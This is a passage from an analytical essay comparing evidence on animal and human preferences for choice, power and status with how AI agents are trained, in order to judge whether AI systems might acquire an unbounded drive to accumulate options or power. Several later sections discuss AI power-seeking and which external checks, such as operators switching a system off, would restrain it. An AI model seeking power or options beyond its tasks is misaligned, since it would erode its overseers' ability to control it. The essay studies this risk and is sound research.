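Karsina, Thompson and Rodriguez (2011), in *Effects of a History of Differential Reinforcement on Preference for Choice*, tested the role of learning directly by changing the rewards for choosing. They used differential reinforcement, which means rewarding one behaviour more than another. Undergraduates played a computer game in which they entered three numbers and sometimes won points. In the free version, they picked any three numbers from eight. In the restricted version, the computer picked the numbers and the student decided only their order.

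In the procedure Ackerlund Brandt describes, each student first played 32 rounds in which the computer assigned the free or the restricted version, then eight in which the student could choose between them. Students won points about half the time in both versions. Seven of the 11 students did not prefer the free version, and four of those seven strongly preferred the restricted one. Karsina and colleagues then made the free version award points more often for these seven students. All seven came to prefer it strongly, and five kept the preference after the extra points stopped. The researchers started this training at different times for different students, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the shifts.

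The experiment shows that a fairly short history of reward can create a preference for choice in adults who lack one, but it doesn't show that ordinary life creates the preference in everyone else. Most of the students did not prefer choice before the training, which is hard to explain whether the preference is innate or learned from years of good experiences with choice. Perhaps they cared little because even the restricted version left them something to decide.

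Karsina and colleagues also tried the opposite training, in which the restricted version gave rewards more often, but it did not increase any student's preference for that version. It may be easier for people to learn to like choosing than to learn to dislike it. But the opposite training always came after the training in favour of free choice, so the order might explain why it failed.

Ackerlund Brandt tried both kinds of training with 11 of the preschoolers. For 25 sessions, one option led to a plate of eight favourite foods and the other to a food the child ranked low. The children took the better food in these sessions. Ackerlund Brandt then made the treats identical again.

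Five children who started with no preference learned that picking for themselves brought better food, and three of them came to prefer it. Two other children with no initial preference learned the opposite, that the experimenter's picks brought better food, but they also came to prefer picking for themselves. One did so in about 13 of the 15 trials per session and the other in about 11. Four more children preferred picking for themselves from the start. The opposite training made one of them indifferent, but it did not lastingly turn any of them towards the experimenter's picks.

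If opposite kinds of training have the same effect, the difference in food cannot be the whole cause. Four children in the original test also moved from indifference to a preference for choosing, even though the treats were identical throughout. Familiarity with the two options may have been enough to cause this shift, or the children may have started with a slight preference for choosing that took time to show.

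Across the experiments that *Choice versus no choice* reviews, 103 of 131 participants preferred having a choice, eight preferred having none, and 20 had no particular preference. In most of the studies, however, the preference did not last. This fits learning better than innateness, because a learned preference should fade once choosing stops being rewarded, while an innate one should be more durable. But people may also have become bored with the task.

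A cleaner test would raise birds from hatching in conditions where having a choice never benefits them, then let them choose between the free and forced branches. If they still preferred the free branch, they could not have learned the preference from the benefits of choosing. The present evidence suggests that experience can strengthen the preference and sometimes create it, and that an inborn leaning may make it easier to learn.

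### Why selection might favour a liking for control

An inborn liking for control would have to do something for an animal that hunger, thirst and fear do not already do. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv doubt that death alone gives enough feedback for animals to adapt as well as they do. One wrong action can kill an animal, so it cannot try everything, and populations are often small compared with the number of possible behaviours. They argue that a liking for control could make up for this lack of feedback.

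Feedback on each step can make a solution much easier to find. Suppose a combination lock has five dials with four positions each, which gives 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 combinations. If the lock gives no sign until it opens, a person trying combinations at random will need 1,024 attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, they will need at most 20 attempts, four per dial. Survival and death give an animal feedback only at the end, like the silent lock, while an inner signal such as pleasure or unease responds to each step, like the click.

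Klyubin and colleagues' central hypothesis is that a single inner signal of this kind could serve every species. An individual could work out the signal from its present situation, and the signal would speed up evolution by helping individuals survive. Their candidate is how much influence an animal has over what it later perceives. They point out that many things animals seek also increase their options. A bacterium surrounded by sugar lives longer and can reach more places, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more possible mates, and a person with money has more opportunities. Similarly, players of the board game Othello made a breakthrough when they began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

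A drive like this could also explain why an animal wants options that are useless to it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) distinguishes the ultimate cause of a behaviour, its contribution to reproduction, from the proximate cause, the drive the animal acts on. Selection can favour a drive because it helps on average, and the drive will still operate where it doesn't help. A pigeon might want a second key in an experiment because wanting more options helped its ancestors elsewhere.

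One objection to a general drive for control is that hunger and fear already give an animal frequent feedback. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) suggests that a general drive would guide animals where no specific one has formed yet, and that it might then "crystallize" into specialised drives. But if this has already happened many times, modern animals may have many specialised drives and little of the general one. Klyubin and colleagues also think it unlikely that living things measure and maximise their influence directly, though they might do so approximately. An exact calculation requires a model of the outcome of every available action.

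*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) makes the weaker claim that evolution must have produced some kind of inner preferences, because nature gives organisms no reward function (a rule that assigns a reward to each situation). This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that organisms evolved a preference for control, since a preference for sugar would fit the claim equally well.

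### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin and colleagues call their measure empowerment and define it as a channel capacity. In information theory, a channel's capacity is the most information it can carry from a sender to a receiver. For empowerment, the signal sent is the agent's action, and the signal received is what the agent senses afterwards. An agent has high empowerment if you could infer a lot about which action it took from what it senses later.

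Let *a* be an action, *s* a later sensor reading, and *p*(*s* | *a*) the probability of that reading after that action. Empowerment is then

max over *p*(*a*) of Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s* | *a*) log₂ [*p*(*s* | *a*) / *p*(*s*)].

The sum covers every combination of action and reading, and gives the average information, in bits, that the reading provides about the action. One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities. "Max over *p*(*a*)" means choosing the mix of actions that makes the sum largest.

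Consider an agent on a large grid that can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. It always knows its position, and if it walks into a wall it stays put. Because the result of each action is certain, the agent's empowerment is log₂ of the number of squares it could reach.

| Position | Squares within one step | One-step empowerment | Squares within two steps | Two-step empowerment |
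|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Boxed in | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The corner shows why the definition includes a maximum. Three of the agent's five actions leave it in the same place. If it used all five equally often, it would stay put 60% of the time, and its position would carry only 1.37 bits of information about its action. If it makes the three possible results equally likely, the figure rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

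An agent can have many actions and no empowerment. Suppose a strong wind carries the agent to one of the five nearby squares at random, whatever it does. The agent still has five actions and could end up on any of five squares, but its empowerment is zero because its actions don't affect where it goes. This makes empowerment a good measure of control. It also closely resembles instrumental divergence, which Mistry and Liljeholm used in their slot-machine experiment. If the player sees only the tokens, their room with two different machines has an empowerment of 0.7 bits per play, the same as its divergence.

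Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. The two actions have the same result for an agent that senses only the page, but different results for one that also feels its hands. Similarly, when a pigeon chooses between two keys that deliver identical food, the second key adds one bit of empowerment if the bird's sensor registers which key it pecked, and nothing if it registers only food. The empowerment hypothesis could therefore fit either a pigeon that prefers having two keys or a pigeon with no preference, so the pigeons' preference supports it only weakly.

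The simulations in the 2005 paper evolved sensors and movements but not motives. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on a grid around a source that gave off a signal. Over 1,000 generations, a program made random changes to the agent's sensor and kept the designs that scored highest on four-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty for complexity. Near the source, the best sensors tracked the agent's position relative to it, while farther away they tracked the source's direction. In another experiment, the program evolved the set of moves the agent could make.

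The researchers chose empowerment as the measure of success, so these results show what evolution might produce if it favoured empowerment, but not that it does. Klyubin and colleagues describe an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash and see it. Selection for empowerment would preserve its eyes and its flash even if the flash were useless, whereas natural selection would probably remove both because they use energy.

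In later simulations, the researchers made empowerment the agent's own goal. One agent balanced a pole upright on a moving cart without being told to, and Salge and colleagues' agents rearranged a world of blocks. These agents behaved sensibly, but they sought control only because their programmers had given them that goal.

### Letting the reward evolve

A stronger test would leave the agent's motives open and see which ones emerge. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out a framework for doing this, now known as the optimal reward problem. Let *F* be success over a whole life, such as the number of offspring or the total points earned. Let *R* be the reward that the agent learns from as it goes along. The problem is to find the *R* that leads to the greatest success on average:

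*R*\* = argmax over *R* of E[*F*(life of an agent that learns from *R*)].

E is the average over many lives and environments, and "argmax" picks the *R* that makes this average largest. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) uses a similar formula to describe nature, where evolution slowly changes what animals find rewarding and learning quickly changes how each animal pursues those rewards.

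The best *R* may differ from *F*. An animal that found only reproduction rewarding would get no feedback for most of its life, and might starve before learning to eat. It would do better if food were rewarding too. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, conclude from this evolutionary view that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. An animal would want both sugar and control for their own sake, but control would be less directly linked to reproduction.

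*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposed searching for good reward functions and tried candidates one by one. According to *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020), that method was too slow to find anything more complex than, for example, a preference for certain objects.

Zheng and colleagues instead used gradient descent to train a neural network that produced rewards. They trained new agents to maximise those rewards over lives of many episodes, and trained the reward network to increase the points agents earned over their whole lives. The network could therefore reward anything that eventually helped agents earn more points.

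Curiosity emerged in a world of empty rooms with a hidden goal. The network rewarded agents for visiting new places, but only until they found the goal. In another world, agents had to pick up a key before they could open any of three boxes. The key earned no points, and agents trained only on points never learned to open a box. Agents trained on the learned reward, which reflected the need for the key, came close to the best possible strategy.

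Although the key was useful only as a means, it became rewarding because this helped agents learn. This is a small example of what the evolutionary account of control requires. But the network had picked out one object that was always useful in its world, which is much more specific than a general liking for control.

Another result looks more like keeping options open, but only around a change whose timing the network had learned. In one world, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalize agents for sticking to the better object. The agents became less predictable and adapted faster after the swap. If the reward had favored keeping options open in general, it would have discouraged commitment all the time.

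So a general reward for control did not emerge in Zheng and colleagues' worlds, as far as they report. This is only weak evidence that it wouldn't emerge elsewhere, because they built a few small worlds, mainly to study exploration, and a specific rule worked well in each. They also don't report comparing the learned rewards with empowerment. A fairer test would use worlds so varied that having more influence was usually useful but no particular object or place reliably was. Experimenters could then calculate the empowerment of each situation and check whether the learned reward rose with it.

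Abrantes and colleagues' simulations cannot settle the question either, because the reward in them did not evolve. Evolving rewards and training agents on each one takes a great deal of computing, so the team instead rewarded agents directly for the survival and reproduction of their genes. A preference for control might have emerged if they had let the reward evolve.

Zheng and colleagues' results also help explain why evolution might favour drives over fixed habits. The learned rewards still worked when the researchers gave agents new ways to move or a different learning method. Two methods that passed on behaviour directly did badly when the researchers reversed the agents' controls. Similarly, a drive can remain useful when an animal's body changes, such as when it loses a leg. But when nothing about the agent changed, one of the methods that passed on behaviour worked better than the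 learned rewards. An animal that lives much as its ancestors did may get more from a ready-made habit than from a general drive.

### What each origin would mean for AI

If the preference for control is innate, it is evidence about what long selection builds into an animal before it learns anything. That evidence is relevant to AI only if some part of AI development plays the role of evolution, which is a separate question. The reason evolution favoured the preference must also apply to AI. If evolution favours inner signals because death provides so little feedback, an agent that receives a score every few steps needs them less. The argument applies better to agents that work for hours and receive a single score at the end.

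If animals learn the preference, the argument can apply to AI without a counterpart to evolution, because rewards alone can produce the preference, as they did in the students Karsina and colleagues studied. We can also predict more specifically that agents should come to prefer having options if options led to more reward during their training, and that developers could weaken this preference by changing the tasks. If the preference is innate in animals, developers have less reason to expect that changing the tasks alone would work.

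A learned preference for control can fade in people when choosing stops bringing rewards, because they keep learning throughout an experiment. This is less reassuring for AI agents, because developers usually stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it. The model can still respond to new information, but encountering useless options will no longer change its parameters. The preference could therefore persist until somebody trained the model again.

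## Measuring the limits of the biological drive

Even if animals and people value control for its own sake, they may want only a limited amount of it. The drive might be local, concerning only the individual's own surroundings. For example, someone who likes choosing their own lunch need not want to choose everyone else's. The drive might also be satiable, weakening once the individual has a certain amount of control. Or it might have no such limits and seem modest only because others restrain it.

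A dog that stops eating because it is full has a limit built into its appetite. If it stops because someone has shut the larder, the limit is imposed, and the dog will start again when the door opens. The same distinction matters for whether option-seeking leads to power accumulation. If a drive for control stops by itself, a mind that works in a similar way might stop too, but if only rivals, death or scarcity stop it, a similar mind that doesn't face those obstacles might keep going.

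### Freedom from others and influence over them

The animal experiments cannot show whether the drive is local, because they let animals control only their own food, movements or shocks. The evidence on this question comes from people, and it is mixed.

Power can give a manager influence, the ability to tell other people what to do, and autonomy, the ability to ignore what many other people want. In *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) investigated which of these makes people want power. Across nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, people who experienced power as autonomy wanted more of it, while experiencing it as influence made no difference. *Power within the organisation* (2016), a summary of the research by the consultancy Impact International, reports that people chose autonomy 2.5 times as often as influence.

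This fits an earlier suggestion by van Dijke and Poppe (2006), in *Striving for personal power as a basis for social power dynamics*, that people pursue power over others to gain control over their own lives. They thought that the intrinsic motive for power over others that many writers had proposed lacked a theoretical basis. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel reached a related conclusion from a laboratory experiment that measured several motives separately. Most participants valued the right to decide because they disliked interference from others, not because they enjoyed power or even freedom of choice.

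A wish to be left alone is probably harmless for most people, but it stays local only if a person can satisfy it locally. A ruler who cannot bear interference may try to control everyone able to interfere, which can be a lot of people.

### Paying for power over a stranger

Economists have tested whether people will pay for power over others. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) ran their Power Game with 288 students. A player and an anonymous stranger each start with $12.30. The player can keep this equal split or pay up to $2 for the right to set the stranger's earnings at anything from $0 to $16.30. Buying this right never increases the player's own earnings, which depend only on the price paid.

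Some players might buy it because they want the stranger to have more money, or less. The experimenters identify these players in the second part of the game. Suppose a player pays $1 and gives the stranger $15. The experimenters later offer that player a plain choice between the same result, which is $11.30 for the player and $15 for the stranger, and $12.30 each. A generous player should choose the first option again, but a player who paid for the pleasure of deciding no longer gets that pleasure from it and should take the $12.30.

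About 28% of the students paid in the first part and refused in the second. About 36% valued power for itself, counting those who also cared about the stranger's earnings. Another 47% paid nothing in either part. The 28% were willing to give up more than a tenth of their possible earnings, comparable to the about 17% of extra reward that people in an earlier experiment gave up to choose for themselves. They also used their power erratically, setting the stranger's earnings almost anywhere in the permitted range, whereas nearly all the students who cared about the stranger's earnings always gave the maximum.

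In one variation, players set the earnings of a charity, and the group that valued power for its own sake almost vanished. It also vanished when paying only made a computer pick the stranger's earnings at random. When the researchers lowered the ceiling to $12.30, so that players could no longer be generous, about as many people wanted power, but they would pay less for it. So people seem to want to decide directly what happens to another person, which is much narrower than wanting influence over the world.

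In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let 193 students choose how much power to buy in each of 11 rounds of a game. The student and a partner again started with $12.30 each, and the student could spend up to $2. Each dollar spent let the student raise the partner's earnings by up to one amount or lower them by up to another, and these amounts changed from round to round. If both were $2, a student who spent $1 could set the partner's earnings anywhere from $10.30 to $14.30. Gidseg sorted the students into four types based on what they did.

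| Type | Share of students | What they did | Average effect on partner, per round | Purchases larger than needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | Raised the partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once | +$0.40 | 43–44% |
| Benevolent | 28% | Raised them, never lowered them | +$0.89 | 15–17% |
| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once or never | +$0.08 | 0–11% |
| Malevolent | 10% | Lowered them, never raised them | −$1.11 | 18–29% |

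The last column counts purchases that gave a student more power than they used. In the example above, a student who spent $1 and then raised the partner's earnings by only $1 could have done so for 50 cents. On average, students left 24% of the power they bought unused. Some may have misread rounds that allowed them only to raise or only to lower earnings, but students still left 13% unused in rounds that allowed both. They had to pass a quiz on the rules first, and the unused share did not decline with practice.

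Students also played a version in which they could change only their partner's points, which were worth nothing. Even so, 132 of the 193 did so more than once. The benevolent students bought about as much power over points as over money. The malevolent students bought much less power over points if they had played for money first, which suggests that they cared about doing actual harm. When Gidseg offered students a choice between the result they had bought and $12.30 each, the three types that regularly bought power chose the $12.30 at least 74% of the time.

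These results are strong evidence that people like having a range of options, but the points game makes it less clear that they like power. A student who enjoys setting a number that affects nobody may simply like having a choice, as a pigeon does when it prefers two keys to one. Pikulina and Tergiman's charity variation is evidence against this explanation, since a simple liking for choice should have persisted there. But perhaps people regard giving to charity as a duty, which would make choosing the amount less enjoyable.

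The prices in these games were also lower than they look. Gidseg's students played 50 rounds across all parts of the experiment, and one round drawn at random set their pay. A dollar spent in any round therefore cost them two cents on average. Economists often pay participants this way because someone who cares only about the final payment should treat every round as if it counted. But a student who enjoys deciding gets that enjoyment in every round and pays for it in only one. Boredom could add to the effect, since students might buy power to have something to do.

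Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, recruited 1,800 people in six countries for a different test. They first looked for two ways of dividing money between two strangers that the participant liked equally. One always gave each stranger 2,000 points, and the other gave one stranger 3,000 points and the second an amount that the researchers adjusted over ten rounds. For example, a participant might like a split of 3,000 and 1,400 as much as the equal split. The participant could then pay to choose between those two divisions for a new pair of strangers, or let another person choose. Since the participant liked both divisions equally, choosing brought no better result.

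Among the 1,514 people for whom the method worked, 41.4% paid to keep the decision, giving up an average of 8.2% of their endowment, and 18.8% paid to avoid it, giving up an average of 4.7%. The other 39.8% would pay nothing either way. Enjoyment of choosing could again explain some of this. But the people who paid more for the decision also tended to value equality less, think better of authoritarian government and favour hierarchy between social groups. Enjoying choice gives someone no obvious reason to approve of authoritarian government, so the test probably does detect a desire for power.

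These results conflict with Neri and Rommeswinkel's finding about most people to different degrees, depending on the test. About 36% of people valued power for itself in Pikulina and Tergiman's game, and about 41% paid to keep the decision in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's, so most people in each game showed no such preference. But about 76% of Gidseg's students bought power more than once, and they usually rejected the results they had bought when offered them without the power. Price may explain part of the gap, because Gidseg's students could buy a small amount of power for five cents, while the lowest price above zero in Pikulina and Tergiman's game was 25 cents. The drive therefore extends to other people's earnings in at least a large minority of people, and perhaps in most when the price is low enough.

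### Whether people ever have enough control

If power and choice satisfy the same need, having plenty of one should reduce the desire for the other. *Power and choice* (Inesi, Botti and colleagues, 2011) tested this in six experiments. In one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, participants read a description of a boss or an employee and imagined themselves in that role. They then considered buying ice cream or glasses from a shop with three options or one with fifteen. Those who had imagined being the powerless employee were willing to drive farther or wait longer to reach the shop with more options. In other experiments, people deprived of choice expressed more desire for a powerful position.

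Inesi and colleagues also predicted and found a threshold. Once people had either power or choice, adding the other made little difference, as one would expect from a satiable drive. In a made-up example, people with neither might rate their satisfaction at 3 out of 10, people with one at 7, and people with both at 7.5.

The experiments show more clearly that people dislike having no control than that they stop wanting more. People who imagined being employees wanted more ice cream flavours to choose from than people who imagined being bosses, but this could be because power reduces the desire for options or because powerlessness increases it. Even when returns diminish, a person whose satisfaction would rise from 7 to 7.5 with a second source of control still has a reason to take it if they give up nothing in exchange. Imagining being a boss for a few minutes is also a weaker experience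 of power than running a company for ten years.

Lammers and colleagues tested satiety more directly by varying what people gained. Gaining autonomy reduced their desire for power, but gaining influence did not. The drive may therefore have a natural end, but I worry that a person who seeks freedom by gaining influence may never feel that they have enough.

*Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, by Leach, Weick and Lammers, helps explain why influence might not satisfy people. The researchers combined new data from 298 people with data from 498 participants in earlier studies, including two of the nine by Lammers and colleagues. Participants recalled a time when they had controlled others, lacked control over others, been free of others' control or been under it. They then rated how much control they had had over what happened to themselves and to other people.

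The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. People felt much freer when they controlled others than when others controlled them (*g* = 1.41), but hardly any freer than when they lacked control over others (*g* = 0.15). They also felt about as free when controlling others as on their last trip to buy groceries. Influence may therefore help someone escape another person's control but add little freedom after that. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.15 runs from −0.47 to 0.77, so a moderate benefit remains possible. In a survey of 266 students, the link between influence and control over one's own life also weakened at higher levels of power.

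Lammers took part in both projects, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Mayiwar and Lai (2019) independently replicated a related experiment from 2009, with 295 participants instead of 113. The original experiment found that influence and autonomy had opposite effects on how much people stereotyped others, but similar effects on their readiness to act. In the replication, the difference in stereotyping was weaker, and neither kind of power increased readiness to act compared with a control group. In their reply, *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers argued that the results still largely supported theirs, and blamed the differences on an unreliable questionnaire and a change in the instructions.

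That dispute concerns the method, not satiety. Many of these studies ask people to spend a few minutes remembering or imagining having power, and the effects may be small or depend on how the task is worded. A better test would follow people for a year or two as they gained real authority at work, and check whether those who gained the most freedom lost interest in further promotion.

### Status and the problem of being ahead

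Status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. It differs from power, since a feared official may have little status and a respected retired teacher may have a lot. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews a large body of research and concludes that it is. People's self-esteem and health appear to depend on their status, and people monitor it closely and react strongly to threats to it. This pattern holds across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

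The desire could still fade once people have enough respect. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) studied the related question of whether people want high status or higher status than others. They put 226 students in groups of five and used invented ratings to tell each student that their own status was 4 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that the rest of their group averaged 4 or 6. The students then answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life.

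Students with a respect rating of 6 felt better if the others had a 4 than if everyone had a 6, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). But students felt no better when everyone had a 6 than when everyone had a 4, at least during an hour in a laboratory with people they had just met.

In a survey of 715 people, Anderson and Hildreth asked participants to choose between two situations. For example, your status might be 5 while everyone else averages 6, or it might be 4.5 while everyone else averages 4. One can represent a person's satisfaction as

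own status / (others' average status)<sup>γ</sup>,

where γ is 0 for someone who cares only about their own level and 1 for someone who cares only about how it compares. A person with γ = 0 prefers the first situation, because 5 is more than 4.5. The second becomes more attractive once γ exceeds ln(4.5/5) / ln(4/6), which is about 0.26. Different participants faced different trade-offs of this kind. Overall, they preferred to rank above others, even if everybody then had less status.

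No fixed amount of respect is sure to satisfy a desire like this, because a person who has plenty can lose their lead whenever someone else gains. But neither study tested whether people who are already well ahead want to be further ahead. Someone might be content to be slightly more respected than their colleagues. The desire could then be satisfied in one person, but never in everyone in a group at once. Gidseg's results also count against the idea that people buy power to gain status, because students bought no more power when their partner would find out what they had done.

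### How groups restrain people who want to dominate

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm drew on reports about dozens of small societies to argue that many such societies are equal because their members work to keep them equal. In a chimpanzee group, a strong male and a few allies can intimidate the others. In what Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, the rest of the group forms the stronger coalition and dominates anyone who tries to rule them. They usually begin with gossip, ridicule and disobedience. If that fails, they may depose the offender, move away, drive him out or, in extreme cases, kill him.

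Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari, described a mild way of keeping hunters humble. When a hunter killed a large animal, the others complained that it was thin and worthless. One man told Lee that a successful young hunter comes to see himself as a chief and everyone else as his servants, and that the insults cool his heart.

Boehm took this constant effort as a sign that the desire to dominate had not gone away. That seems plausible, though it does not show that the desire is common. People lock their doors even though few of their neighbours are burglars, and a band might likewise need its sanctions for only one or two members in each generation.

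Other anthropologists give more weight to circumstances. James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, pointed out that people are hard to rule if they eat their food soon after getting it, move camp often and carry their own weapons. Nobody depends on any particular person, and a bully risks being shot in his sleep. On this view, the ability to walk away may explain much of what Boehm attributed to coalitions. Boehm replied that egalitarian behaviour appears in many different environments, so the environment cannot be the whole explanation. One weakness in his evidence is that visitors are more likely to record a dramatic killing than an uneventful year. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow reject the idea that all early humans lived in egalitarian groups, and describe societies that switched between hierarchy and equality with the seasons.

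Whatever keeps small groups equal can fail. Fishing peoples on the Pacific Northwest coast of America, who stored large catches of salmon, had hereditary nobles and slaves. A leader with armed followers is much harder to resist when people cannot leave their stores or land. The anthropologist Laura Betzig compared many societies and found that men who could settle disputes in their own favour without fear of punishment tended to have the most wives. In some early empires, rulers kept hundreds of women.

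Such rulers show how far some people go when nobody can stop them, but they don't represent people in general, because ambitious people are more likely to reach a throne. Rivals can restrain a ruler, but they can also give him a reason to accumulate more. A ruler who stops gathering soldiers while his neighbours continue may lose everything, so some accumulation that looks like endless appetite may be self-defence. Removing all rivals could therefore reduce accumulation in some cases and increase it in others.

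### Which limits could carry over to another mind

A limit is built in if it would remain after the obstacles were removed. The anonymous games come close to testing this, because the stranger cannot retaliate, complain or learn who made the decision.

| Source | Finding | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lammers and colleagues | Gaining autonomy reduces the desire for power | Built in |
| Inesi and colleagues | Power and choice substitute for each other | Built in |
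| Pikulina and Tergiman | 47% pay nothing for power over a stranger who cannot retaliate | Built in, or a habit learned among people who can |
| Gomez-Martinez and Herz | 18.8% pay to avoid deciding for others | Built in |
| Anderson and Hildreth | People want more status than others have | No fixed limit, but rivals impose one |
| Boehm | Groups ridicule, desert or kill would-be rulers | Imposed |
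| Everyday life | People tire, age and die, and have limited time and wealth | Imposed |

The clearest built-in limit is that many people will not pay even a small price for power over others, although only about a quarter of Gidseg's students mostly refused to. This evidence comes from real choices made by people in several countries, though little money was at stake. The evidence for satiety is weaker because much of it depends on imagined or remembered power.

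Even a built-in limit on the human drive for control may not carry over fully to AI agents. People may lose interest in further options because they can pay attention to only so many. An agent that could keep track of thousands of options might have the same kind of limit at a much higher level. The limit also carries over only if the agent shares whatever causes it. If people are content with autonomy because it leaves them time for friends, food and sleep, an agent with no such competing interests has less reason to stop there.

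The external limits on people's pursuit of power apply to AI systems only where the same obstacles exist. An AI system does not age, and its operators can run many copies of it, so two old checks on ambitious people do not apply. Other limits may apply more strongly, since operators can switch off a system far more easily than a band of hunters can depose a bully. Yann LeCun argues that AI has no drive to dominate because it did not evolve. If he is right, coalitions would have less to restrain.

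Limits imposed by others can also become self-restraint. Boehm later suggested that groups punished bullies for thousands of generations, which left more descendants of people who could restrain themselves and helped produce the human conscience. If he was right, part of the restraint that people now show in an anonymous game was once imposed by rivals. An agent could acquire similar restraint if its training reliably penalised grabbing power, but having a humanlike desire for control would not be enough.

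## Comparing natural selection with the training of neural networks

Whether animals' inborn preferences tell us anything about AI depends on which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. Gradient descent is the obvious candidate, because it improves a network in many small steps, much as selection changes a species over many generations. The trained network would then correspond to an evolved animal. Gradient descent could instead correspond to the learning an animal does during its life. In that case the developers take evolution's place, since they try out network designs and rewards and keep the ones that work.

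### Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares gradient descent to learning within a lifetime. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's), Byrnes considers an agent that learns to play Pac-Man. Engineers write code that trains the agent to play well. Byrnes likens the code to a genome, the training to an animal's learning, and the trained agent to an adult animal.

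| In animals | If gradient descent corresponds to evolution | If gradient descent corresponds to learning within a life |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The developers' search over designs and rewards |
| Genome | The network's parameters | The training code, including the reward |
| Learning within a life | What the network picks up during a task | Gradient descent |
| Adult animal | The network at work | The trained network |
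| Most relevant evidence about control | Preferences that animals are born with | Preferences that animals learn from reward |

Byrnes argues that automated search is better suited to finding programs for specific tasks than to finding learning methods. A program that recognises trucks in photographs needs a vast amount of detail about trucks, but it runs in a fraction of a second, so a computer can test and adjust it millions of times. A learning method rests on a few general principles and can take weeks to run, so it is easier for people to design than for a computer to find by trial and error. People also designed every well-known learning method themselves rather than finding it by automated search, just as the Wright brothers designed their aeroplane after studying soaring birds.

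Large language models are a less clear case. Byrnes concedes that GPT-3, an early one, learned in a loose sense while it processed a text, and that gradient descent had produced this ability. Newer models reason at length before they answer, which makes them look a little more like brains, which evolution built but which then learn for themselves. But people still write the training method and choose the rewards, and gradient descent still directly adjusts the network that acts. Byrnes's comparison therefore seems better for most of today's training.

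If so, the most relevant evidence from animals and humans is about learned preferences. Karsina and colleagues' experiment, which trained students to like choosing, matters more than the evidence from zoo animals with large natural ranges. An innate drive would correspond to something a programmer writes into the reward, such as a bonus for reaching new places, and an agent trained without any such bonus has no counterpart to an innate drive. The argument from animals then rests on weaker evidence, because the experiments on learning gave mixed results.

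### How the differences affect the argument

Gradient descent differs from natural selection in five ways that affect how much we can infer about trained networks from an evolved liking for control.

| Difference | Natural selection | Training a network | Effect on the argument from animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process adjusts | Genes, which build a brain that then learns | The parameters that produce the behaviour | Weakens it, because training can shape specific behaviour directly |
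| Feedback | A few bits per life | Often a score for every word or every task | Weakens it, except when one score covers hours of work |
| What survives the learner | Genes, and whatever others have copied | Everything stored in the parameters | Weakens it, because a network needs fewer ready-made drives |
| Competition to reproduce | Constant, and success is relative to rivals | Usually none within a training run | Weakens it for dominance, unless agents train against each other |
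| Foresight | None | Developers choose the tasks and the rewards | Weakens it if developers look for the trait and can detect it |

Genes can influence behaviour only indirectly. The human genome has about three billion letters, while a brain has about a hundred trillion connections, so the genome cannot specify each one. It has to rely on crude mechanisms such as a taste for sugar, and a general liking for control may be another. Gradient descent can adjust an agent's response to each situation, so it could train the agent to keep a second route open in one kind of maze without giving it a general liking for options. However, neural networks seem to favour simple solutions. If spare options help in thousands of different tasks, one general liking for them may be simpler than thousands of separate habits.

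Training can give a neural network far more feedback than natural selection provides. If an animal can leave between zero and seven surviving offspring, the final number carries at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3). A language model that learns which of 50,000 possible words came next in a sentence can receive nearly 16 bits from that one word. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, an optimist called Simplicia argues that such dense feedback leaves little room for strange motives. Evolution selected only for which genes spread, so any drives that helped them spread could take hold, whereas developers can correct a network on billions of examples.

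Her pessimistic opponent, Doomimir, points out that developers then put the model through reinforcement learning. When the only feedback is whether a program passed its tests, the model receives at most one bit for what may be hours of work, which is closer to how evolution works. Simplicia replies that most of the model's abilities come from imitating human text, and that developers often penalise it for straying far from what it would have written before this training. Her reply is convincing when reinforcement learning makes small corrections, but becomes weaker as developers use it to teach the model more of its abilities.

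Dense feedback can also favor option-seeking. If keeping spare options raises the score, gradient descent will reinforce that behavior faster than natural selection could. More feedback makes the agent's behavior depend more closely on what the tasks reward.

### What death erases

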